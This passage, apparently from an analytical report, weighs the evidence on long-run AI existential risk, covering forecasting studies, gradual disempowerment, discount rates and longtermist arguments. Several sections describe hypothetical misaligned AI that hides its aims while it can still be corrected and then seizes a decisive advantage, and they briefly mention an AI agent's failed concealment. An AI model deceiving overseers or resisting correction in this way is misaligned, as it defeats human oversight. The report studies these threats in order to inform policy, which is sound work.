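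|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 7.3% | 31% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 64% |

The figures for two decades are calculated as if each decade were an independent test. But a danger that stays hidden for one decade will often stay hidden for the next, so the real fall would probably be smaller than these figures suggest.

People who start from different beliefs can still agree on how strong the evidence is. A quiet decade multiplies the odds of the risk by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, if the danger usually stays hidden, and by about 0.21 if it usually shows. These factors are the same whether someone initially puts the risk at 1% or 50%. But nobody can calculate them for a warning made without predictions of what people should see and when.

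### Dangers that show early and dangers that hide

People who fear an AI takeover disagree about what would come before it. Some expect AI systems to misbehave openly while they are still weak. They think that if training produces misaligned systems, the early ones will pursue their goals clumsily, and people will catch them grabbing resources or resisting correction long before any could succeed. Anyone who holds this view should think a decade without such incidents unlikely, so a decade without them would count heavily against it. This applies only to a decade in which companies widely deploy capable agents. If such agents arrive in the 2050s, a 2030s without incidents would be much weaker evidence.

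Others expect misbehaviour to appear only once systems are powerful, because a system that understood its position would behave well while people could still correct or replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scenario, in which a misaligned system acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, potentially after a period of deception. On this view, a decade without visible misbehaviour would be nearly as likely if the danger were real as if it were not.

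Researchers who worry about concealment have to look for it directly. They can give a system a chance to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching, or train a deceptive model on purpose and check whether their detection methods catch it. Suppose the methods catch nine in ten of these deceptive models and wrongly flag one honest model in twenty. A clean result would then lower the estimated probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 1%. This result would be weaker evidence if models trained to deceive are easier to catch than those that become deceptive by accident. Systems that are only starting to conceal things should also fail at it fairly often, as the Claude agent on GitHub did.

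### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In gradual disempowerment, no AI system has to seek power at all. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they need people. AI could remove that need in stages:

1. Firms replace workers with AI, which runs without rest and which they can copy for the price of computing power. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
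2. People lose their wages, and with them the spending and the power to strike that help steer the economy. Before this shift, by the paper's figures, consumer spending made up about 70% of US output, and pay had stayed at about 60% for over a century.
3. Governments raise more tax from AI profits and less from workers, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue already show this pattern. If AI also does the work of police and soldiers, no human officer is left to refuse an order.
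4. AI produces more of what people read and watch, and supplies more of their company. In the past an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.
5. The economy, culture and the state stop correcting one another. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, for example, they depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them.

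People could end up living comfortably but deciding nothing, or they could become unable to afford land, energy and food because AI-run firms outbid them. Either could happen even if every AI system always did exactly what its user asked.

For years, much of this would look like success. Output would grow, public services might improve and human art might flourish. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A decade without disasters would therefore roughly match their expectations. It would count against their view if, over a decade, AI became very capable and widely used, yet people kept their share of income and went on making the important decisions.

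Some forecasts of this risk include dates. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, and placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. If people plainly still hold control in 2040, the period in which Critch saw most of the danger will have passed.

### Would people notice and respond?

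In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, even though people interpret new technology, organise against it and fight over it. Jedlička also expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour of failure can bring down a sound bank.

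History supports the claim that people resist, but it doesn't show that they usually win, and Jedlička uses the historical cases only to illustrate patterns. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance, but reply that firms enriched by AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion. If Jedlička is right, the coming years should bring strikes, laws and boycotts that change how firms and governments use AI. If these come but the handover continues at the same speed, that favours the pessimists.

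In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that everyone would lose power. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The few people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated in a small group. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI does what its makers want is about a tenth as likely as either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

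This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would be left in charge. But permanent rule by a few owners and officials could also drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The owners' power may not be secure either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs.

Davidson also argues that work on this problem can wait, because a slow process becomes visible over time, and people will later understand it better and have stronger AI to help them. This argument holds only if people notice the problem while they can still act. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which governments rush relief to industries that visibly collapse but for decades neglect the slow erosion of people's economic role. This is a scenario rather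 than evidence, but governments do notice emergencies more easily than trends. In Davidson's own sketch of how the danger could become real, people come to prefer AI systems that play it down.

### What to measure

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that should change before the harm becomes irreversible. It is useful only if it is clearly more likely to change when the danger is real than when it is not. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each part of society, but most have an obvious weakness.

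| Area | Proposed indicator | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Economy | AI's share of output, counted apart from labour and capital | Statisticians would have to agree what counts as AI's contribution |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | A manager may sign off on a decision without really making it |
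| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people | Many works mix human and AI contributions |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Some may do people good |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Laws were growing longer before AI |
| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Much of it may be secret |

Kulveit and colleagues note that nobody knows where the tipping points lie or has a reliable way to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Until researchers make progress on both problems, these indicators would make poor triggers for policy, though collecting the data now would provide a baseline.

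*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale measurements of this kind, from real conversations with AI assistants. The researchers looked for signs that people were losing a sound understanding of their own situation, for instance by forming false beliefs about reality. They found that some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word, and that some users treated the AI as an authority. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential for such harm became more common over time. The researchers do not know why, and a change in who leaves feedback might explain it. The measurements concern individuals, so they provide little evidence about whether firms or parliaments still answer to people.

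### Finding questions that resolve early

The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for questions that resolve early and would tell people the most about the long-run risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a good deal. The answers formed a branching "conditional tree", because some events depended on others. For example, an expert might name a sign to watch for by 2030, then assume it had appeared and name what would matter most by 2050.

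The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then forecast each event and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk, much as participants did for the 2023 cruxes. The researchers used these forecasts to calculate each question's value of information as a percentage of the maximum possible.

The superforecasters also rated the informativeness of the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were rated more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 40. Among those that resolve from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

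| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| AI seeks power and its developers try to disable it, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Success of work on aligning superintelligence | Forecasting site | 0.28% |
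| AI passes a demanding Turing test | Forecasting site | 0.27% |

The best question for 2030 is close to an indicator of gradual disempowerment. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Even so, it provides less than 4% of the information that a perfect question would. On a similar logarithmic scale, the quiet-decade example scores about 4% if the danger usually stays hidden and about 46% if it usually becomes visible. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that these superforecasters expected to learn little by 2030 about extinction by 2100.

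The scores come from only eight people making difficult guesses, often very quickly. The experts were all highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues could not separate the effects of expertise from those of prior opinion. Both groups found questions about concrete harms very informative, but the experts put more weight than the superforecasters on whether alignment had worked. Nobody yet knows whether people will change their minds as they predicted, and the researchers suggest checking as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

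### Asking the same people again

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* surveys the same people every month, so it can show whether they change their minds, unlike a new survey with new respondents. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. Participants answered on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the two groups are slowly moving closer together on how important AI will be. About three-quarters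 of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

The next round, in May and June, covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The experts answered separately for two scenarios, one where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one where by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. In September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compared the experts' overall figures with the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question.

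| Forecaster and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Anyone can observe how fast AI progresses over the next four years, and the experts' estimate for the century changes by a factor of five depending on that speed. Their main reason was that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the following round, the panel also linked rapid progress to large benefits, including a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

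The experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such a disaster happens, the experts thought it equally likely to come before or after the end of 2035. Together these medians imply roughly a 31% chance by then, so the experts expect no such disaster by that date, and its absence would do little to refute their forecast.

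AI models could repeat exercises like these daily at little cost. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. They did markedly worse on conditional questions about a year ago, and researchers think they still trail the best superforecasters on those. Like people, they also underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it did.

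A conditional forecast can also mislead officials who want to know what a policy would do. If governments restrict AI mainly after frightening events, forecasters might correctly say that catastrophe is more likely when there are restrictions, even if the restrictions reduce the danger. Alexander describes how researchers at the institute are studying the difference between such a forecast and a policy's actual effect. They use a computer strategy game because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

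Signs of gradual disempowerment may be the hardest to forecast. Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) found that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not.

### Can a theory survive every quiet decade?

Critics object that a danger compatible with any amount of calm cannot be tested, so governments should ignore it. They have a point. If calm is equally likely with or without the danger, it is no evidence either way, and the case for the danger has to rest on other arguments. People who believe in the danger also can't treat calm as proof that AI systems are hiding their aims. Scheming systems might avoid some clumsy mistakes that honest ones make, but the effect on belief would be tiny. If a quiet decade were 99% likely with the danger and 95% likely without it, a 10% belief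 in the danger would rise only to 10.4%.

Researchers can still test the separate claims behind the theory that AI poses a long-run existential risk, including whether training produces unintended goals, whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and whether detection methods catch planted deception. If results repeatedly go against these claims, estimates of the risk should fall, even if no catastrophe was predicted for this period. Forecasters who keep postponing the date without lowering their estimate deserve less trust each time.

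Sceptics' predictions are testable in the same way. Some panel members thought that warning events would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If serious incidents happen and no such rules follow, that reason for calm weakens.

### What incidents with today's systems can tell

Alarming incidents may reveal just as little about AI in the 2050s. Developers may build those systems on different principles, and will probably have fixed many of today's faults. An incident is also weak evidence if it would often happen even without the risk. The visible sign in the earlier example had only a 5% chance of appearing without the risk, so it raised belief in the risk to 31% or 64%. If an incident has a 90% chance of happening when the risk is real and a 60% chance when it isn't, it raises a 10% belief to only 14%.

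The smaller disaster the panel considered may be of this kind. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and either could happen even if there were no danger of AI takeover.

What happens after an incident can be more informative than the incident itself. If developers remove a fault and it does not return in stronger models, that is evidence that they can correct their systems. If it returns in a subtler form with each generation, the problem may well persist in future designs.

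The next ten or twenty years can also show how governments react to advanced AI. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting a first release, because the models were already out, but it is evidence that a government can restrict an advanced AI system at short notice.

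## How much weight to give harm that lies decades away

A government that can restrict AI at short notice still has to decide how much to spend, or give up, to prevent harm that may come in 30 or 50 years. Economists handle the delay with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down a future cost or benefit against a present one. At a rate r, a sum due in t years is worth this much today:

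present value = future sum / (1 + r)^t

### Three reasons to mark down later harm

People may be richer by the time the harm arrives, and losing a pound hurts a rich person less than a poor one. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a study for the British Treasury, assumes that incomes grow by 1.5% a year and that each 1% rise in income makes an extra pound worth 1.25% less. On those figures, losing a pound in 30 years is about as bad as losing 57 pence now. This reasoning hardly applies to deaths, because richer people will also pay more to stay alive. Freeman and Groom suggest that the money value of health could rise by about 2% a year, which would cancel most of the discount.

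An analyst who has already multiplied a loss by its 1% probability should not discount it again because it may never happen. But the analyst should discount for the chance that something else ends civilisation first, because preventing the AI disaster would then have saved nobody. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a benefit 30 years away loses about 3% of its value.

Pure time preference means giving harm less weight only because it comes later. Its defenders point out that people are impatient, and that a democratic government should perhaps follow its citizens' preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow added that, without any time preference, a small gain to endless later generations could oblige the present generation to give up most of its income. Many people also feel that they owe more to their children than to strangers in the year 3000.

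Opponents of discounting reply that when a person is born has no bearing on how much they suffer. Being impatient about one's own pleasures doesn't give anyone the right to discount another person's life. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would count as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. A direct limit on how much one generation must sacrifice would resolve Arrow's worry. Special duties to one's children don't justify giving less weight to every stranger born after them. Where lives are at stake, the opponents have the better argument.

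Freeman and Groom keep the British figure for pure time preference at 0.5% a year, while noting that good evidence on public preferences is scarce and that some accounts of welfare put it at zero. At 0.5%, harm loses 14% of its weight over 30 years and 22% over 50. For an AI danger in the 2050s, the choice between 0.5% and zero therefore matters less than the other parts of the discount rate. It matters far more over 1,000 years, when a rate of 0.5% divides the weight of a harm by nearly 150.

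### What the choice of rate does

Take a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, and the table gives its present value.

| Years until the loss | No discounting | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10bn | $8.2bn | $7.4bn | $5.1bn |
| 30 | $10bn | $5.5bn | $4.1bn | $1.3bn |
| 50 | $10bn | $3.7bn | $2.3bn | $0.3bn |
| 100 | $10bn | $1.4bn | $0.5bn | $0.01bn |

If the harm is 30 years away, a $3 billion measure that removes the whole risk is worth buying at a discount rate of 2% or 3%, but not at 7%.

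Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for distant harm. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar of harm 100 years from now counts as 37 cents today at 1% and less than one cent at 5%. The average is 19 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.7%, well below the midpoint of 3%, because nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case.

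In October 2026 the British government changed the discounting rules in *The Green Book* (2013), HM Treasury's manual for judging public projects. The main rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The review proposed lowering the rate further after 30 years, to 2.5% and later 2.25%. It also proposed a rate of 1.5% for projects that work like insurance for society, such as pandemic preparedness, because they pay off when people are worst off. Preventing an AI catastrophe might qualify. At 1.5%, the expected loss in the example would be worth $6.4 billion today if it lay 30 years away.

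US agencies use higher rates when they assess regulations. The White House budget office issued guidance based on a 2% rate in 2023, but withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 guidance, agencies are asked to report results at both 3% and 7%, and may add a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. The 7% reflects what private investment earns before tax, on the reasoning that money spent on prevention could have gone into business instead. The office that reviews federal rules uses only the 7% rate for its running total of regulatory costs and savings, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. A 2% rate still applies to some 30-year decisions, but Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, limits it to choices such as whether to lease or buy, or which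 of several ways to reach the same goal is cheapest.

### Why money measures fit extinction badly

Economists value safety by measuring what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum, called the value of a statistical life, works well enough for deciding whether to install road barriers. But multiplying it by 330 million Americans gives $3.3 quadrillion, nearly 120 years of the country's output, which nobody could pay.

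The 7% rate also assumes that returns on other investments could make up for the loss, but after extinction nobody would be left to receive them. Counting deaths misses a future in which people survive under permanent AI control, and it puts no value on the generations who would never exist. For projects large enough to change the growth of the whole economy, Freeman and Groom advise officials to assess the effects on welfare directly instead of using any standard rate.

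The method is more reliable when a policy lowers everyone's risk of death by a small fraction of a percentage point, because people often make choices about risks of that size.

### The case that ignores distant generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the method in just this way. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether the US government should buy a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and argue as follows:

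1. The package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the costs come at the start and all the benefits after ten years, a 7% rate reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

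By one estimate, about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the benefits to everyone else are ignored. With less cautious inputs (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak step is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine thousands of possible versions of the world and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is a judgement, and it has the least support in the case of AI. AI safety and governance take up at most $10 billion of the package, and the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making another Covid-19 less likely, so the package could be well worth its cost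 even if the AI part achieved nothing. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, in which case the risk in this decade is lower than they assume.

### Moving the danger to 30 or 50 years

Suppose the same $400 billion, spent now, prevents the same 0.1 points of risk, but the catastrophe would have come in 30 or 50 years. Discounting lowers the benefit, and so do the deaths in the meantime of people now alive. Shulman and Thornley give the surviving share only for ten years, but a simple model extends it. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80, people alive today hold this share of the years of life at stake after T years:

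share = ((80 - T) / 80)²

This gives 77% at ten years, close to their 80%, then 39% at 30 years and 14% at 50. The table uses their 80% for ten years and the model's figures after that.

| Danger arrives in | Who counts | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | All Americans alive then | $1,042bn | $945bn | $646bn |
| 10 years | Only those alive now | $833bn | $756bn | $517bn |
| 30 years | All Americans alive then | $701bn | $523bn | $167bn |
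| 30 years | Only those alive now | $274bn | $204bn | $65bn |
| 50 years | All Americans alive then | $472bn | $290bn | $43bn |
| 50 years | Only those alive now | $66bn | $41bn | $6bn |

If the harm is ten years away, the package is worth its cost in every column. If it is 30 years away and only people now alive count, the package is not worth its cost at any discount rate shown. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. That would multiply every figure by five and make the package worth its cost at 30 years with discount rates of 2% and 3%, but not at 50 years.

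Most of the difference comes from counting people born between now and the catastrophe, which doesn't require a view about the far future. A child born in 2040 would be 36 in 2076, and governments already plan for such people when they store nuclear waste or set carbon targets. If the value of a life also rises with incomes, at 1.5% a year, the 50-year benefit to everyone then alive goes from $290 billion to about $610 billion at the 3% discount rate, and the package passes the cost-benefit test again. For a danger 50 years off, the ordinary case holds if a government counts the next two generations and uses a low discount rate, but not if it relies only on the self-interest of people alive today.

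### How much Jones would spend

In a March 2025 draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a typical 40-year-old who chooses how much to spend over ten years to reduce a single risk, at the end of the decade, that AI kills everyone. The risk starts at 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter. With no weight on future generations, the optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for the decade. If the danger is 20 years away, optimal spending falls to 10.2% a year.

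These budgets look far too large on the draft's own figures. Spending 15.8% of output a year lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but with output of $85,000 per person, the spending costs about $134,000 per person over the decade. The model appears to measure the value of a life in years of income but spending in ten-year blocks. If both are measured in years, the same assumptions justify no spending unless a year's output could remove more than about 80% of the reducible risk. Some spending may still be justified, because the first few billion dollars may buy far more safety per dollar than the model's smooth curve allows, and Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI over a decade is less than 0.01% of US output a year. But the claim that self-interest justifies spending a tenth of national income is unreliable.

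The way Jones treats ageing still helps test longer horizons. He assumes that a 40-year-old has 40 years left and reduces the $10 million value of that life in proportion to the years already lived. With his 1% discount rate, this gives the most a typical person should pay to remove the entire 1% risk.

| Danger arrives in | Value of the remaining life | Worth of removing a 1% risk, today | Share of output per year until then |
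|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $7.5m | $68,000 | 8.0% |
| 20 years | $5m | $41,000 | 2.4% |
| 30 years | $2.5m | $18,000 | 0.7% |
| 50 years | $0 | $0 | 0% |

Zero is too low a figure for the benefit at 50 years, since today's children would still be alive, but the benefit to people now alive does shrink the further away the harm is. Jones also tries a version that includes one future generation the size of the present one. The benefit to that generation does not shrink in this way, so even with a modest weight it would eventually make up most of the total.

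Self-interest can also favour taking the risk. In slides on an earlier study, Jones (2025) reports that people would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 33% in return for rapid growth from AI, if each doubling of income is worth the same to them. If extra income loses its value faster than that, they would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even this more cautious group would accept about 25%, because AI would reduce their risk of dying from other causes, such as cancer. If the danger is 50 years away, the gamble is better still for anyone over 40, who would benefit from the cures and probably die before the catastrophe. An argument that counts only people now alive therefore may not favour caution about a distant risk.

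### The longtermist case

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, which they take to begin a century from now. Applied to extinction, the argument has five premises:

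1. The expected number of future people is enormous. If humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives a century, 100 trillion people are still to come.
2. Their lives will be good on the whole.
3. Other things equal, a world with more good lives is better.
4. A benefit does not matter less because it comes later.
5. People today can make a predictable difference to whether that future happens.

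If all five hold, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives in expectation, far more than any ordinary programme could save.

Philosophers have attacked most of these premises. Thorstad lists ways to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, including the view that creating happy people does not make the world better, the worry that our descendants might suffer, and the possibility that wiser and more numerous successors would replace us. Greaves and MacAskill reply that someone who rejects the third premise can still care about the far future, because present choices may also affect how well people live in it. An AI that locked in a bad form of government for a million years would harm people who would exist anyway.

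Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on the argument. If the absence of future generations is an overwhelming loss, a tiny cut in risk justifies almost any burden on the present generation. A government that followed the argument might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stop working on anything slightly dangerous, and voters would remove it. They propose that governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and add long-term projects such as refuges to the extent that citizens want to pay for them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the budget for these projects would be $1.65 billion a year.

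Public opinion on this question may be easy to change. In one survey, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted participants to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked participants to suppose that life in the future would be much better than now. Answers that depend so much on the prompt are a weak mandate for heavy spending.

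### Does our influence fade?

Christian Tarsney challenges the fifth premise in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). If a policy prevents extinction this century, the difference it makes lasts only until some later event cancels it. For example, another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or intelligent life might eventually have arisen again even if the extinction had happened. If such events occur at a rate of q a year, the chance that the policy still matters after t years is about e^(-qt).

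If every year of civilisation is worth the same, the policy's total benefit is proportional to 1/q. A rate q of 0.1% a year gives 1,000 years' worth of value, and 1% gives 100. If civilisation instead spreads through space at a steady speed in all directions, the settled volume grows with the cube of time, and the total benefit becomes proportional to 1/q⁴. A rate ten times lower then makes the policy 10,000 times as valuable.

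Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, because even a small chance of a very low q and a huge civilisation outweighs everything else. But Tarsney also finds that, on some reasonable views of the world, nearly all the expected value comes from those small chances. A government that would not stake its budget on a one-in-a-million chance of an astronomical reward therefore has good reason to hesitate over longtermism too.

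### Why a high risk does not strengthen the astronomical case

It seems obvious that the more dangerous the world is, the more valuable it is to make it safer. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows that this can fail. Let the risk of extinction be r in every century, and let each century that humanity survives be worth v. The chance of surviving the first n centuries is (1 - r)^n, so the expected value of the future is:

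v(1 - r) + v(1 - r)² + v(1 - r)³ + ... = v(1 - r) / r

If humanity gets through this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, so survival is worth:

v + v(1 - r) / r = v / r

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and the gain is:

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

If every century carries the same risk r of ending civilisation, the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. For example, if r is 20%, a cut of one-tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survivors can expect five centuries, counting this one. If r is 1%, the same cut raises the chance by only a tenth of a point, but survivors can expect 100 centuries. In both cases, the cut adds an expected ten years of civilisation. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one expected century.

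One century of human life is still worth easily enough to justify ordinary spending, but the value is no longer multiplied by the millions that make all other concerns look trivial. This result depends on the assumptions. If a policy lowered the risk by a tenth in every century, rather than only in this one, it would gain about half a century at a 20% risk per century and 11 centuries at 1%. If each century is worth more than the last (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the gain from a one-century cut is f × v / r, where f is the fraction of the risk removed and r is the risk per century, so a higher risk makes safety work less valuable.

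### A danger concentrated in one period

Longtermists reply that the risk will not stay constant. On the view known as the time of perils, humanity is passing through a short period in which it can destroy itself but cannot yet protect itself, and anyone who survives it will be safe for a very long time. If the risk is r this century and a much lower s in every later one, survival is worth v / s, and the gain becomes:

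f × v × (r / s)

With r at 30% and s at 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 300 centuries.

Some of the forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 thought much of the danger would be spread over 1,000 years. To see how this affects the astronomical case, we can spread a total risk of 30% evenly over ten centuries, which gives about 3.5% per century.

| Pattern of risk | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
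|---|---|
| 30% this century, then 0.01% a century | 300 centuries |
| 3.5% a century for 10 centuries, then 0.01% | 25 centuries |
| 3.5% a century for 100 centuries, then 0.01% | 1.1 centuries |
| 3.5% a century for ever | 0.1 centuries |

Spreading the danger over 1,000 years makes action now about a twelfth as valuable, because less of the risk falls in this century, when present policy can affect it, and people saved now must still survive the other nine centuries. The gain is still 25 centuries, which is huge. The argument that action now has astronomical value fails only if the danger stays at that level for far longer, so it depends more on how low the risk eventually falls than on how high it is today.

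There are some reasons to expect existential risk to fall over time. AI that stayed under human control might guard against later dangers, and richer societies might spend more on safety. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell which suggests that humanity may now be advanced enough to face high risks but not rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. On that view, faster growth could be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but much less from a hostile AI that could follow them.

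None of this shows that the risk will fall to something like 0.01% a century and stay there. The danger could last a long time if each new generation of AI has to be made safe all over again, or if people lose influence gradually. The astronomical case depends on a confident forecast of safety over thousands of years, but the best evidence of skill at long-range forecasting covers 25 years and a favourable topic. The interests of people who will be alive in 30 or 50 years are a much firmer basis for policy, and they can justify substantial spending to address an AI danger at that time if the measures work. Whether to spend the money now or later is a separate question.

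## Acting early or waiting for better evidence

Even if preventing a danger decades away is worth the money, a government must still choose between spending now and waiting until it knows more. AI researchers have argued about that choice for years, often using two comparisons.

In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would reach Earth in a few decades. They thought humanity would be unlikely to just tell the aliens to call when they arrived, but that it was treating AI more or less this way.

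Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the danger from AI to overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng accepts that Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, but sees nothing productive to do about it today. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to misallocate resources. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, but did not want to sit on one.

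### Where the two comparisons part

Both comparisons assume part of what they are meant to prove. The alien comparison assumes that the danger is certain and its date roughly known, because the aliens have announced their visit. The Mars comparison assumes ample warning, since Mars cannot become overcrowded until people have reached it, settled it and greatly increased in number.

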